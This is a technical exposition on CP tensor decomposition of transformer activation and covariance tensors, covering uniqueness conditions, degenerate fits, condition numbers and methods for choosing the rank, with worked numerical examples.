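An exception might arise because information persists in the residual stream. If every feature appeared at one layer and then kept a constant strength, only 12 layer factors would be possible up to scale, one for each starting layer. Any 13 features would then include two with the same layer factor, so the decomposition would not be unique. Real features also grow, fade and interact, so their layer factors need not coincide exactly, but the generic theorem does not rule out the simple case.

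A generic limit is also no guide to how many components are worth fitting. A decomposition with 693 components would be unique, but it would compress the data by only about 1%, because it has 583,506 free parameters after allowing for rescaling and the tensor has 589,824 entries.

An algorithm can sometimes show that a particular tensor's decomposition is unique, without relying on results about typical tensors. Kothari, Moitra and Wein (2024), in *Overcomplete Tensor Decomposition via Koszul–Young Flattenings*, describe one that finds an exact decomposition with the fewest possible components and certifies that it is the only one. The certificate applies to that tensor's entries, so it would hold however the network produced them.

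### Components that share a factor

Often only a few components of a decomposition are not unique. Suppose that three components have layer factors (1, 2), (1, 2) and (1, 5), and that their feature factors are linearly independent, as are their token factors. The product in the two-slice argument then has eigenvalues 2, 2 and 5. The eigenvector for 5 is unique up to scaling, so the data determine the third component. But every nonzero vector in the plane spanned by the first two feature factors is an eigenvector for 2, so the data don't determine which two vectors in that plane are the feature factors.

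The decomposition is only partially unique in this case. The data determine the sum of the first two components, the plane that their feature factors span, and the layer factor they share. Apart from that layer factor, the sum is a matrix with one row per coordinate and one column per token. Splitting this matrix leaves the same *G* free as in any matrix factorization, so PCA and ICA would give different answers.

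PCA has a similar ambiguity when two eigenvalues are equal. In an exact CP decomposition, however, the two true feature factors span the ambiguous plane, and the third component is correct even if it is not perpendicular to that plane. PCA would generally get all three directions wrong unless the features were perpendicular.

*On the Uniqueness of the Canonical Polyadic Decomposition of third-order tensors* (Domanov and De Lathauwer, 2013) treats the uniqueness of a single factor matrix separately from that of the whole decomposition. The distinction matters for interpretation because, in the example, an analyst could correctly report that something doubles between the two layers without being able to identify which direction doubles.

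If features appeared at one layer and then stayed constant, all the features that start at the same layer would form a group, and partial uniqueness implies that CP would recover the total for each group. This total would be what that layer added to the residual stream, which an analyst can obtain without any tensor decomposition by subtracting the previous layer's activations from that layer's. Splitting the total into features would again be a matrix problem, so the layer mode would not help identify individual features.

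### How contexts separate directions

Stacks of covariance matrices have a different third mode, and an analyst has some control over it. A direction's variances across all the contexts form its context factor. Using Kruskal's theorem, Wang and colleagues show that the directions are identifiable if they are linearly independent and no two have proportional context factors. When two context factors are proportional, the pair is never identifiable. If they are equal, for example, the identity

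$$a_1a_1^{\top} + a_2a_2^{\top} = \tfrac{1}{2}(a_1+a_2)(a_1+a_2)^{\top} + \tfrac{1}{2}(a_1-a_2)(a_1-a_2)^{\top}$$

gives a second solution in every context at once. It is the same sum and difference that PCA produced for the two-feature example, now with both squares scaled by one half. The variances remain positive, so requiring non-negative variances does not exclude it.

The context factors can be linearly dependent. Wang and colleagues made an artificial data set by superimposing handwritten digits on photographs of clouds and grass. The first context contained only backgrounds, the second added the digits 0 and 2, and the third added 1 and 2. Since the strength of each digit varied independently, the context factors for 0, 1 and 2 were proportional to (0, 1, 0), (0, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1). The third vector is the sum of the first two, but no two are proportional. The method recovered images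 of all three digits and the contexts in which they appeared. PCA and most of the other tensor algorithms did not produce interpretable images, so a decomposition that is likely to be unique can still be hard to find.

#### Comparing the cases in which each method fails

Even when the true directions are perpendicular, which suits PCA, using several contexts can help. PCA on one context cannot determine two directions if their variances in that context are equal. A joint decomposition that requires perpendicular directions fails only if their variances are equal in every context. Wang and colleagues measure this difference by the codimension of the ill-posed set, the set of inputs for which a method has no unique answer. Codimension is roughly the number of independent conditions an input must meet to be in the set. It is one for PCA and *k* for the joint decomposition of *k* contexts.

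Wang and colleagues argue from this that the joint decomposition should usually be more stable when data are limited. A problem becomes very sensitive to errors when its input is close to the ill-posed set, and a typical input should be farther from a set of higher codimension. Their simulations fit this expectation, and their method was among the fastest and most accurate of those they compared on data with 60 perpendicular directions in 100 dimensions, 50 contexts and 1,000 samples per context.

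The count assumes that variances in different contexts can vary independently, but in practice they may not. Fifty random samples of the same web text are formally 50 contexts, but two features with nearly equal variances in one sample will probably have nearly equal variances in all of them. The advantage depends on contexts that change the features' variances by different amounts.

Failure also takes fewer coincidences without the assumption of perpendicular directions. Proportional context factors are then enough to cause it, which requires only *k* − 1 coincidences. With two contexts, one coincidence is enough, as with PCA. The codimension of PCA's ill-posed set also does not show whether PCA's unique answer is the right one.

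#### More directions than dimensions

Unlike standard ICA, a joint decomposition of covariance matrices can identify more directions than the space has dimensions. Because the two feature factors of each component are identical, the generic theorems above do not automatically apply, and Domanov and De Lathauwer derive separate limits for this case. For 768 coordinates and 50 contexts, Kruskal's theorem generically guarantees uniqueness for up to 792 directions, and their result raises this limit to 815. With 768 contexts, their limit is 1,496. These conditions are sufficient, so uniqueness may hold beyond these limits. With a modest number of contexts, however, the guaranteed number of directions only slightly exceeds the number of dimensions, whereas SAE dictionaries often have many times more directions than dimensions.

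#### Choosing the contexts

*Tensor-based second-order causal discovery* (Ouyang, Wang and Seigal, 2026) shows how few contexts can be enough when researchers design them. The goal is to find which variables in a linear system cause which others. A covariance matrix alone is not enough to determine this. For instance, if one variable equals twice another plus independent noise, a model with the causal arrow reversed and different noise variances gives the same matrix. So the researchers intervene in each context by cutting selected variables off from their causes, then stack the inverses of the resulting covariance matrices into a tensor.

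Every variable then has a known pattern of contexts in which the researchers did or did not intervene on it. The causal structure is identifiable if all the patterns are different, but if two variables have the same pattern, the arrow between them can remain undetermined. Since *n* interventional contexts allow 2ⁿ patterns, *p* variables need only about log₂ *p* interventional contexts, plus one context with no intervention. For 768 variables, ten interventional contexts would be enough, plus the one without intervention.

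The same idea could guide the choice of prompts for an activation tensor. An analyst who suspects that two features have blended could write prompts in which only one of them varies, such as formal and informal texts that are all in French. The analyst has to guess what the features are, and this method separates only features that the prompts vary by different amounts.

### Changing the coordinates of the feature space

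The feature factors of an exact CP decomposition also avoid PCA's dependence on units. Multiplying every activation vector by an invertible matrix *M* changes each component's feature factor from *c* to *Mc* and leaves its layer and token factors unchanged. An invertible map preserves linear independence, so all the k-ranks stay the same. If the original decomposition was unique, the new one is too, and multiplying its feature factors by *M*⁻¹ recovers the original ones.

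The covariance matrices in the two-feature example transform differently but lead to the same conclusion. *C*₁ and *C*₂ become *MC*₁*M*ᵀ and *MC*₂*M*ᵀ, and the product in the two-slice argument becomes

$$(MC_2M^{\top})(MC_1M^{\top})^{-1} = M\,(C_2C_1^{-1})\,M^{-1}$$

The product's eigenvectors are *Ma*₁ and *Ma*₂. If *M* doubles the second coordinate, the product has rows (4, −1.125) and (0, 1), and its eigenvectors are the stretched features (1, 0) and (0.6, 1.6).

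This property is an advantage for the vectors inside an attention head, which have no natural scale. It also explains why an analyst can compress the feature space without harming an exact decomposition. If the feature factors are linearly independent, they stay so after projection onto a subspace that contains them all, and the analyst can then map the results back to the full space.

Feature factors need not be perpendicular, so projecting new activations onto them can give misleading scores. Suppose again that *a*₁ stands for French text and *a*₂ for formal text. Their dot product is 0.6, so projecting activations onto *a*₁ would make formal English look partly French. Wang and colleagues instead multiply activations by the pseudo-inverse of *A*, which is the ordinary inverse in this example. An activation vector (*x*, *y*) then has a French score of *x* − 0.75*y* and a formality score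 of 1.25*y*, so *a*₂ scores 0 for French and 1 for formality. If the model is exact, these scores are uncorrelated within every context, and they stay the same after any invertible change of coordinates.

The guarantee covers exact decompositions and maps that transform every activation vector in the same way. When the fit is approximate, a stretch changes how much each coordinate's error counts, so the best-fitting components can change too. Dividing each activation vector by its own length falls outside the guarantee because the divisor varies between vectors. This division can turn an exact sum of a few components into a tensor that needs many more.

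## Noise, near-duplicate factors and fits that do not exist

An analyst who fits a CP decomposition to recorded activations looks for the *R* components that leave the smallest squared error:

$$\min_{a,\,b,\,c}\ \sum_{i,j,k}\Big(x_{ijk}-\sum_{r=1}^{R}a_{ir}\,b_{jr}\,c_{kr}\Big)^2$$

Exact uniqueness theorems do not guarantee that a fitted decomposition recovers the true components. An algorithm can settle on a poor fit, or a best fit may not exist. Even when one exists, a little noise can move it far from the true components.

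### Alternating least squares

Alternating least squares improves the factors of one mode at a time. For a 12 × 64 × 768 tensor from GPT-2 Small and a chosen rank of 20, it works as follows:

1. Choose 20 layer factors and 20 token factors, usually at random.
2. Multiply each layer factor by its token factor, which gives 20 patterns over the 768 pairs of layer and token. For each coordinate, run an ordinary linear regression of its 768 values on these patterns. The coefficients are the new feature factors.
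3. Find new layer factors in the same way from the token and feature factors, with one regression on 49,152 values for each layer.
4. Find new token factors from the layer and feature factors, with one regression on 9,216 values for each token.
5. Return to step 2, and stop when a full cycle barely reduces the error.

No step can increase the error, because each regression finds the best values for the factors it changes. But the error can level off above its minimum. Suppose a tensor is the sum of two components, one with strength 2 and factor (1, 0) in every mode, the other with strength 1 and factor (0, 1). The best single-component fit is the stronger component, which leaves a squared error of 1. If the layer and token factors both start at (0.4, 1), the first regression gives a feature factor proportional to (0.32, 1). The next two give (0.26, 1) and (0.16, 1), and the algorithm converges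 to the weaker component, with a squared error of 4. Starting from (0.6, 1) leads to the stronger one.

Researchers usually run the algorithm from many random starts and keep the fit with the smallest error. This makes finding the best fit more likely but does not guarantee it. De Silva and Lim (2008) wrote in *Tensor rank and the ill-posedness of the best low-rank approximation problem* that they knew of no algorithm that always reaches the best fit. Updating all the factors together does not remove the dependence on the start either. When Wang and colleagues compared 13 methods on simulated covariance matrices, nonlinear least squares, which updates the factors this way, was accurate on average but sensitive to its starting point.

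### A best fit may not exist

De Silva and Lim show that a tensor with three or more modes, unlike a matrix, may have no best approximation with *R* components. Their main example uses two vectors *u* and *v* that are not proportional, with ⊗ standing for the outer product:

$$T = u\otimes u\otimes v + u\otimes v\otimes u + v\otimes u\otimes u$$

This tensor has rank three, but the following sum of two components comes as close to it as we like:

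$$T_n = n\left(u+\tfrac{v}{n}\right)\otimes\left(u+\tfrac{v}{n}\right)\otimes\left(u+\tfrac{v}{n}\right) - n\,u\otimes u\otimes u$$

Multiplying out the first component gives the term *n* *u*⊗*u*⊗*u*, which the second component cancels. The three terms that contain *v* once add up to *T*, and the remaining terms shrink toward zero as *n* grows.

The two-slice argument shows why no two components sum exactly to *T*. With *u* = (1, 0) and *v* = (0, 1), the first slice of *T* has rows (0, 1) and (1, 0), and the second has rows (1, 0) and (0, 0). Multiplying the second slice by the inverse of the first gives a matrix with rows (0, 1) and (0, 0). An exact decomposition into two components would require two independent eigenvectors, but this matrix has only one, (1, 0). For *T*ₙ, the same product has the eigenvectors (1, 0) and (1, 1/*n*), which approach each other as *n* grows.

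| *n* | Size of each component | Cosine between the components | Error relative to the size of *T* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | about 10 | −0.985 | 10% |
| 100 | about 100 | −0.99985 | 1% |
| 1,000 | about 1,000 | −0.9999985 | 0.1% |

Every fit with two components leaves some error, and a large enough *n* always gives a smaller one. So no fit is the best.

Tensors with no best fit for a given number of components are not rare. De Silva and Lim prove that no 2 × 2 × 2 tensor of rank three has a best fit with two components, and about 21% of 2 × 2 × 2 tensors with random normal entries have rank three. Among larger three-way tensors, those without a best two-component fit occupy a positive volume, so random data can produce them. The theorem does not show how often they occur among activation tensors. Measuring the error differently does not solve the problem, and adding noise to a tensor that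 has a best fit can produce one that has none. A best fit with a single component always exists.

*T* is also the rate at which the single component *u*⊗*u*⊗*u* changes when all its factors start to move in the direction of *v*. The two large components of *T*ₙ are the component after a small move and the component before it, both multiplied by *n*. An analyst who read them as two internal features would mistake one changing pattern for two opposing ones. De Silva and Lim prove that a two-component fit can fail only in this way, because any tensor that two-component tensors approach but cannot equal has the form of *T*, possibly with different vectors in each mode.

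### Recognizing degeneracy

Psychometricians and chemists noticed these runaway components in numerical experiments and called this degeneracy. The clearest sign is that the components are much larger than the data. At *n* = 100, each component is 58 times the size of *T*, although their sum is within 1% of *T*.

The second sign is a pair of nearly opposite components. The cosine between two components is the product of the cosines between their factors in each mode. In a degenerate pair, each of these cosines is close to 1 or −1, and their product is close to −1. Checking only the feature factors can mislead, because the negative cosine may be in another mode.

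Checking pairs is not always enough. In one family of three-component fits, the dominant parts of the components are

$$-n\,(x+y)\otimes p\otimes q,\qquad n\,x\otimes p\otimes q,\qquad n\,y\otimes p\otimes q$$

These components cancel as a group. If *x* and *y* are perpendicular and equally long, the first component has a cosine of only −0.71 with each of the others, whose cosine with each other is 0. Breiding and Vannieuwenhoven used a family of this kind that converges to a tensor of rank five in *The condition number of join decompositions* (2016). They prove that when a fit diverges, the cosine between a diverging component and the sum of all the others tends to −1, which makes this cosine a more reliable test than the pairwise ones.

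Large, nearly opposite components can appear even when a best fit exists. If two components have similar layer and token factors, step 2 of alternating least squares regresses on two nearly identical patterns, which often produces large coefficients of opposite sign. The analyst can tighten the stopping rule and see whether the components level off or keep growing.

If the components keep growing, their size depends on when the software stopped. De Silva and Lim object to calling the result an approximate solution, because no solution exists. This matters less for compression, since the sum of the components may reproduce the data well, but it is a serious problem when the goal is to interpret the components one by one.

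### Unique components that noise can move

A decomposition can exist and be unique but still be very sensitive to noise. Consider two components of length 1 with layer factors ℓ₁ and ℓ₂, perpendicular token factors *t*₁ and *t*₂, and perpendicular feature factors *f*₁ and *f*₂. Add a small multiple ε of *f*₂ to *f*₁, and subtract the same multiple of *t*₁ from *t*₂. The sum becomes

$$\ell_1\otimes t_1\otimes (f_1+\varepsilon f_2)+\ell_2\otimes (t_2-\varepsilon t_1)\otimes f_2 = \text{original sum}+\varepsilon\,(\ell_1-\ell_2)\otimes t_1\otimes f_2$$

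If the layer factors are equal, the last term vanishes and the data cannot determine the components. If they are nearly equal, the term is very small, and noise of the same size can hide it.

The condition number measures this sensitivity as the largest factor by which a very small change in the tensor can be magnified in the components. The error in the components is therefore at most about the condition number times the error in the fit. To compute it, Breiding and Vannieuwenhoven take, for each component, a set of perpendicular unit vectors that span the changes in the tensor produced by small changes to that component's factors. They put the vectors for all the components in one matrix, and the condition number is 1 divided by the smallest singular value of that matrix. It is large when changes to different components can nearly cancel in the tensor.

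For the two components above, the condition number is 1/√(1 − *c*), where *c* is the cosine between the layer factors and is not negative:

| Cosine between layer factors | Condition number |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 3.2 |
| 0.99 | 10 |
| 0.999 | 32 |

With a cosine of 0.999, noise 1% as large as a component could move the components by about 32%. They would generally be even more sensitive to noise if the token or feature factors were also similar.

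The strengths of the components do not affect the condition number. A weak component can have the same absolute error as a strong one, and thus a much larger relative error. This matters for activations because a feature with little variance may still be important to the network.

Breiding and Vannieuwenhoven tested whether this worst-case measure is too pessimistic. They generated 12,500 tensors with six components, some of them very close to having infinitely many decompositions, and recovered the components with a standard optimizer. In at least 90% of cases, the predicted error in the components was at most ten times the actual error. The condition numbers rose more than a thousandfold from the easiest cases to the hardest, while the fit error stayed at about 1.4 × 10⁻⁷, so a small fit error is poor evidence that the components are right.

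*The average condition number of most tensor rank decomposition problems is infinite* (2019) concerns an average, which rare extreme values can make infinite even if most tensors are well conditioned. An analyst should therefore compute the condition number of the fit at hand rather than rely on what is typical.

#### Kruskal's theorem with noise

*Uniqueness of Tensor Decompositions with Applications to Polynomial Identifiability* (Bhaskara, Charikar and Vijayaraghavan, 2013) extended Kruskal's theorem to approximate decompositions. Ordinary k-rank treats two factors as independent even if they are almost proportional. The robust version counts a set of factors as independent only if the matrix with those factors as columns has its smallest singular value above a chosen threshold. For example, the matrix formed by two unit-length factors with a cosine of 0.99 has a smallest singular value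 of 0.1.

Suppose the robust k-ranks satisfy Kruskal's condition and no factor is longer than some limit. Then any other decomposition into *R* components that respects a length limit and gives nearly the same tensor must have nearly the same factors, up to order and scaling. The length limits exclude degenerate fits, in which some components grow without bound.

The main achievement of Bhaskara and colleagues' theorem is that the error it allows between the two tensors shrinks only polynomially as the problem grows. A direct adaptation of Kruskal's proof would lose accuracy at every step, so the tensors would have to agree to within an exponentially small error. Even the polynomial requirement is strict in practice, because it includes *R*⁶, which is 64 million for 20 components. To guarantee factors accurate to 0.1, the tensors would have to agree to within about two billionths, even before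 counting the other terms. The theorem therefore shows that components converge as the data improve, but it can rarely guarantee the accuracy of a particular fit to activations.

### Neighboring layers

The layer mode of a transformer is prone to near-duplicate factors, because most of the residual stream passes through each layer unchanged. *Layer-Informed Fine-Tuning via Three-Stage Functional Segmentation of LLMs* (2026) reports cosine similarities above 0.95 between activation vectors at adjacent layers in the later part of a model, such as layers 23 to 28. In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025), Csordás, Manning and Potts measured the size of each layer's contribution relative to the residual stream in Llama 3.1 70B. This ratio drops sharply near the middle of the model and rises again only in the last few layers.

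These measurements compare whole activation vectors, not the layer factors of individual components. At a cosine of 0.95, the part of the new vector perpendicular to the old one is 31% of the new vector's length, so some features can still change a lot. A few very large coordinates can also keep the cosine high while the others change. However, if two layers are nearly identical in every respect, every component has nearly the same strength in both. The eigenvalues in the two-slice argument are then all close to 1, and a little noise can mix their eigenvectors.

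Persistent features can be hard to recover accurately even when the tensor covers every layer. Suppose two features have perpendicular token and feature factors, and one appears at layer 1 of a 12-layer model and the other at layer 2. If both then keep a constant strength, their layer factors have a cosine of 0.957, and the condition number is 4.8. In an 80-layer model, the cosine would be 0.994 and the condition number 12.6, but the components would also be larger, so their relative error would be about the same. The extra layers do not help because the two features still differ at only one layer. If the second feature of the 12-layer model appeared at layer 7 instead, the condition number would be 1.8.

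Choosing layers that are far apart should therefore help. *OrthoRank* (2025) supports this for Llama-2-13B and Mistral-7B, where adjacent layers are similar but the differences accumulate, so vectors at the final layer have low cosine similarity with those from much earlier layers. An exception is the "sink" token, which attracts a large share of attention and whose vector barely changes after an early layer. However, a feature's direction has more opportunity to change between widely spaced layers, and CP assumes that it stays fixed.

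### Two similar contexts

The two-feature example, with *a*₁ = (1, 0) and *a*₂ = (0.6, 0.8), shows how much accuracy depends on the contrast between contexts. Suppose that the variance of *a*₁ rises from 1 to only 1.1 in the second context, not to 4 as before, and that the variance of *a*₂ remains 1. The second covariance matrix and the product are then

$$C_2 = \begin{pmatrix}1.46 & 0.48\\ 0.48 & 0.64\end{pmatrix}, \qquad C_2C_1^{-1} = \begin{pmatrix}1.1 & -0.075\\ 0 & 1\end{pmatrix}$$

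Without noise, the eigenvectors are still exactly *a*₁ and *a*₂. An error that raises the off-diagonal entries of *C*₂ from 0.48 to 0.50 is typical in size for a covariance estimated from about 3,000 independent tokens, if the strengths are Gaussian.

| Variance ratios between contexts | Error in off-diagonal entries | Error in *a*₁ | Error in *a*₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 1 | 0.02 | 0.4° | 0.4° |
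| 1.1 and 1 | 0.02 | 12° | 18° |
| 1.1 and 1 | 0.05 | 24° | 52° |

With an error of 0.05, the result is only slightly better than that of PCA, whose two directions are 27 and 63 degrees from the features. With ratios of 1.1 and 1, the analyst would need a covariance error about 30 times smaller than 0.02 to bring the error in *a*₁ back to 0.4 degrees. Sampling error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of tokens, so this would take about 900 times as many tokens. Finding a context in which the variances differ more would be far easier.

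The fit error is not a useful warning sign here, because an exact fit to two contexts always exists. Adding a third context would leave some error, and re-estimating the directions from fresh tokens would show how much they change.

### Constraints and penalties

Tarasov and colleagues note that analysts often stabilize CP by requiring factors to be non-negative, perpendicular or sparse. Each constraint adds an assumption about the data, and a constraint that guarantees that a best fit exists does not necessarily make the components accurate.

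Requiring the factors to be non-negative prevents components from cancelling each other. Each entry of a component is then at most the corresponding entry of the sum, so components cannot grow without limit while the sum stays close to the data. Lek-Heng Lim and Pierre Comon used this to prove that a non-negative tensor always has a best non-negative fit. Yang Qi, Comon and Lim later proved that the best-fitting tensor is almost always unique, but this does not guarantee that its decomposition is unique.

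Requiring only the layer and token factors to be non-negative does not prevent degeneracy. An analyst might leave the feature factors unconstrained because activations are often negative. In *T*ₙ, with *u* = (1, 0) and *v* = (0, 1), every factor is non-negative apart from one minus sign, which can be moved into a feature factor.

Stacks of covariance matrices are a better case. Wang and colleagues require the context factors to be non-negative, which adds no assumption to the model because variances cannot be negative. This constraint also prevents runaway components, because each component adds to the total variance and none can subtract from it. But it does not improve the conditioning. The noisy fits in the table above already have positive variances, so the constraint would leave their errors unchanged.

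Orthogonality also guarantees that a best fit exists. If the factors in just one mode are perpendicular, so are the components, and their squared sizes add up to the squared size of the sum, so none of them can grow without limit. If every pair of components has perpendicular factors in three modes, Breiding and Vannieuwenhoven's condition number is 1, the lowest possible value.

The error from requiring perpendicular factors depends on the mode. Perpendicular feature factors would bring back PCA's main error, since *a*₁ and *a*₂ are 53 degrees apart and no perpendicular pair can match both. Perpendicular layer factors would be wrong for any two features whose layer factors are never negative and are positive at the same layers. Perpendicular token factors would require the components' strengths across tokens to have a dot product of zero, which is unlikely for features such as "French text"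 and "French names".

De Silva and Lim propose **changing the model** by adding the limiting tensors to the set of allowed answers. A two-component search can then return either two ordinary components or a tensor of the form *T*, and a best answer always exists. If the best answer has the form *T*, the analyst learns that two fixed components do not describe the data well. They give explicit formulas for the limits only in the two-component case, but analysts usually want many more components.

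**A ridge penalty** adds λ times the sum of all squared factor entries to the error, so very large components raise the penalty more than they lower the error. It requires no assumption about signs or angles, but it shrinks every component, and the analyst has to choose λ. Among the fits *T*ₙ, the penalized error is lowest at *n* ≈ 16 when λ = 0.001 and at *n* ≈ 87 when λ = 0.00001. The components stop growing in both cases, but λ determines their size.

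## How the chosen rank changes the components

Adding one component to a CP fit can change all the others, unlike in PCA, where solutions are nested. A component found at one rank may therefore have no counterpart at the next.

### Merging and splitting

Suppose that a tensor *Y* has two components, one with the factor *a*₁ = (1, 0) in every mode and the other with the factor *a*₂ = (0.6, 0.8):

$$Y = a_1\otimes a_1\otimes a_1 + a_2\otimes a_2\otimes a_2$$

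| Chosen rank | Feature factors in the best fit | Squared error, as a share of the squared size of *Y* |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | halfway between *a*₁ and *a*₂, 27° from each | 16% |
| 2 | *a*₁ and *a*₂ | 0 |
| 3 | infinitely many solutions | 0 |

At rank one, the best fit merges the two true components. At rank two, the fit recovers both directions. At rank three, it can split a component. For example, it can divide the second component's feature factor into (0.6, 0) and (0, 0.8), while both halves keep that component's layer and token factors. Any other division of the feature factor would fit equally well. If the data were noisy, the extra component would also fit some of the noise.

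*Extracting and Analyzing Rail Crossing Behavior Signatures from Videos using Tensor Methods* (2026) uses a rank of four. It reports that a rank-three decomposition missed meaningful variation within locations, and that some components of a rank-five decomposition overlapped too much to tell apart.

An analyst can't avoid the problem by finding components one at a time. In PCA, one can subtract the first component and look for the best fit to the remainder. Subtracting the blend from *Y* leaves

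$$0.36\,(u\otimes w\otimes w + w\otimes u\otimes w + w\otimes w\otimes u)$$

where *u* is the direction halfway between *a*₁ and *a*₂, and *w* is perpendicular to it. This remainder has rank three, although *Y* itself has rank two. It also has the form of the tensor that has no best fit with two components. Stegeman and Comon (2009), in *Subtracting a best rank-1 approximation may increase tensor rank*, prove that the same thing happens with a typical 2 × 2 × 2 tensor of rank two.

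Components change less when their factors overlap less. If *a*₁ and *a*₂ were perpendicular and one component were stronger, the best single component would be the stronger one, and it would remain at rank two. *Detecting the community structure and activity patterns of temporal networks* (2013) applied a non-negative decomposition to a real network of contacts that changed over time, and most components stayed stable as the chosen rank rose or fell. Checking which components persist across ranks is therefore worthwhile.

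### Why the exact rank does not help

Choosing the rank by computing it from the tensor is difficult even without noise. *Most tensor problems are NP-hard* (2009) extends an earlier hardness result for rational numbers to real and complex numbers. *The Complexity of Tensor Rank* (2016) shows that for real tensors the problem is as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations has a real solution. These are worst-case results, and the rank of a particular tensor can be much easier to compute.

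With noisy data, the exact rank would be useless even if it were easy to compute. Suppose that a 12 × 64 × 768 tensor from GPT-2 Small is the sum of 20 components and a little independent noise in every entry. Its feature unfolding is a 768 × 768 matrix, and the noise gives this matrix full rank. A tensor's rank is at least the rank of any of its unfoldings, so this tensor has rank at least 768. Its rank is also at most 768, because a separate component for each of the 768 pairs of layer and token is enough to reproduce it exactly. The noisy tensor therefore has rank 768 no matter how simple the underlying structure is, and one of its exact decompositions is just a list of the recorded activation vectors.

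The analyst needs to know how many components describe structure that would remain if the noise were different. Several methods estimate this number.

### Error curves

The simplest way to choose the rank is to fit the tensor at several ranks, plot the error against *R*, and look for an elbow, a point after which further components reduce the error only slightly.

The lowest possible error never rises as the rank *R* increases, so a plot of error against *R* has no minimum that identifies the correct rank. If the components' strengths decline gradually, the plot may have no elbow either. The measured error can rise when a component is added if the algorithm stops at a poor solution for the higher rank.

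An extra component can improve the fit even if it captures only noise. In a 12 × 64 × 768 tensor of independent Gaussian noise, the best single component typically accounts for 0.2% to 0.3% of the squared size. A feature that contributes less than this share of the noise would be hard to see on the curve.

Wang and colleagues get a range of candidate ranks with less computation from a scree plot, which shows the singular values of an unfolding in descending order. For a stack of *p* × *p* covariance matrices without noise, the number of nonzero singular values typically equals the rank of the tensor if that rank is at most *p*. The plot cannot show a higher rank because it has at most *p* nonzero singular values.

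Both plots are also harder to interpret for activations, because a single principal component can hold most of the variance in a language model's middle layers. The curve would then drop steeply once and look flat afterward, even if many smaller components were real.

### Core consistency

Bro and Kiers (2003) proposed a diagnostic that tests whether the data fit the CP form. The analyst takes the factors from a CP fit, keeps them fixed, and finds the Tucker core *G* that best reconstructs the data from them. If CP is appropriate, *G* should be close to *I*, the array with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. *The core consistency of a compressed tensor* (2018) gives the score as

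$$100\left(1-\frac{\lVert I-G\rVert^2}{\lVert I\rVert^2}\right), \qquad G = X\times_1 A^{+}\times_2 B^{+}\times_3 C^{+}$$

where *A*, *B* and *C* hold the layer, token and feature factors, the symbol × with a number means multiplication along that mode, and ⁺ marks the pseudo-inverse. A perfect score is 100, and there is no lower limit. Bro and Kiers recommend the largest model that still scores sufficiently well, although they acknowledge that the theory behind the diagnostic is incomplete.

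The score can help detect a bad fit even when the error is small. The degenerate two-component fits *T*ₙ in the previous section score −300 for every *n*, however small their error.

But the threshold for an acceptable score varies. The rail-crossing analysis uses 80, while *An Explainable and Scalable Hierarchical Tensor Framework for Integrating Multi-Omics* (2026) uses between 55 and 60, and keeps the three best ranks if no rank passes. *Core consistency diagnostic aided by reconstruction error for accurate enumeration* (Liu, So and colleagues, 2013) reports that the best threshold rises with the signal-to-noise ratio, which an analyst of activations usually does not know.

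The scores also don't always fall steadily as *R* rises. At the rail crossings, ranks one and three passed, but rank two scored −109.9. The pass at rank one is uninformative, because a properly fitted single component always scores 100. The researchers chose rank four by inspecting the components.

A more serious problem for activation tensors is that the score penalizes having more components than layers. Suppose that a decomposition is exact, with linearly independent token factors and linearly independent feature factors. It is then unique as long as no two layer factors are proportional, but its score is 100 times the rank of *A* divided by *R*. The rank of *A* cannot exceed the number of layers, so 20 true components in a 12-layer model score at most 60. With a threshold of 80, the analyst would reject any such decomposition of that model with more than 15 components.

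Halberg, Bevilacqua and Rinnan (2023), in *Is core consistency a too conservative diagnostic?*, examined whether core consistency is too strict for fluorescence measurements of food and drink, which can contain many fluorescent compounds. For activations, a low score is a reason to look for degeneracy, but it is weak evidence that *R* is too high.

### Similarity across restarts

Another approach is to fit the tensor several times at the same rank, starting from different random factors, and measure how well the results agree. The usual measure is the factor match score (FMS). Scale every factor to length 1, and let λ be the size of each component. For two fits with *R* components each, the score is

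$$\mathrm{FMS}=\max_{\pi}\,\frac{1}{R}\sum_{r=1}^{R}\left(1-\frac{|\lambda_r-\hat\lambda_{\pi(r)}|}{\max(\lambda_r,\hat\lambda_{\pi(r)})}\right)|a_r^{\top}\hat a_{\pi(r)}|\,|b_r^{\top}\hat b_{\pi(r)}|\,|c_r^{\top}\hat c_{\pi(r)}|$$

Hats mark the second fit, and π pairs each component of the first fit with a different component of the second. The last three terms are the absolute values of the cosines between the paired factors. A score of 1 means the fits are the same apart from order, scaling and signs. Some versions leave out the first term, which compares sizes.

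The score multiplies the cosines, so it is stricter than any one of them. Cosines of 0.95 in all three modes give a score of 0.86 if the sizes match. But a high cosine in a short mode may mean little. Two layer factors, each with 12 entries drawn at random between 0 and 1, have a cosine of about 0.75. Analysts should therefore also report the cosine for each mode.

If the chosen rank is too high, runs from different starting points often split components in different ways, and the score falls. *Tensor analysis for lipid transport* (2026) uses a related procedure based on both how well the components fit the data and how stable they are across runs.

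By default, Wang and colleagues choose the largest rank at which the directions agree across restarts. For their artificial images of digits on clouds and grass, they chose rank 17, the largest with an average cosine above 0.8 over five pairs of runs. That threshold is loose for identifying individual directions. In the tensor *Y*, the blend has a cosine of 0.89 with both *a*₁ and *a*₂, so it would count as a match for either.

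Runs can disagree even when the rank is right, because some may have stopped at poor fits. Comparing only the runs whose error is close to the lowest reduces this problem. The runs must also start from different points, since runs from the same starting point will agree at any rank. This happens when a program starts every run from the singular vectors of the unfoldings, as many programs can.

High agreement between restarts shows that the optimizer keeps finding the same answer, which can still be wrong. With one component, alternating least squares reaches the blend in *Y* from almost every random start, so the restarts agree on a direction that is neither of the true ones. Even in pure noise, one component usually fits slightly better than all others, and a good enough optimizer would find it on every run. Agreement cannot establish that the rank is right or that CP is a suitable model.

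### Split halves and subsets

Fitting separate samples tests whether the components depend on the particular data. In a layer × prompt × feature tensor, the analyst can split the prompts into two random halves, decompose each half, and calculate the match score from only the layer and feature factors. The prompt factors can't be compared because the halves contain different prompts. For a stack of covariance matrices, the analyst can split the tokens within every context and compare all the factors.

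Components that fit noise should differ between the halves. A real feature can also fail the test if it is rare, since one half may contain too few examples of it. Merged components can pass if *a*₁ and *a*₂ always have the same relative strengths, because a one-component fit will then find the same blend in both halves. A preprocessing error applied to all the prompts can also produce the same artefact in both halves.

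The test requires a mode whose entries are interchangeable samples. Prompts can be treated this way, but layers cannot, because each layer performs a different step of the computation. There is no obvious way to split a tensor from a single prompt, so the analyst has to record activations for more prompts.

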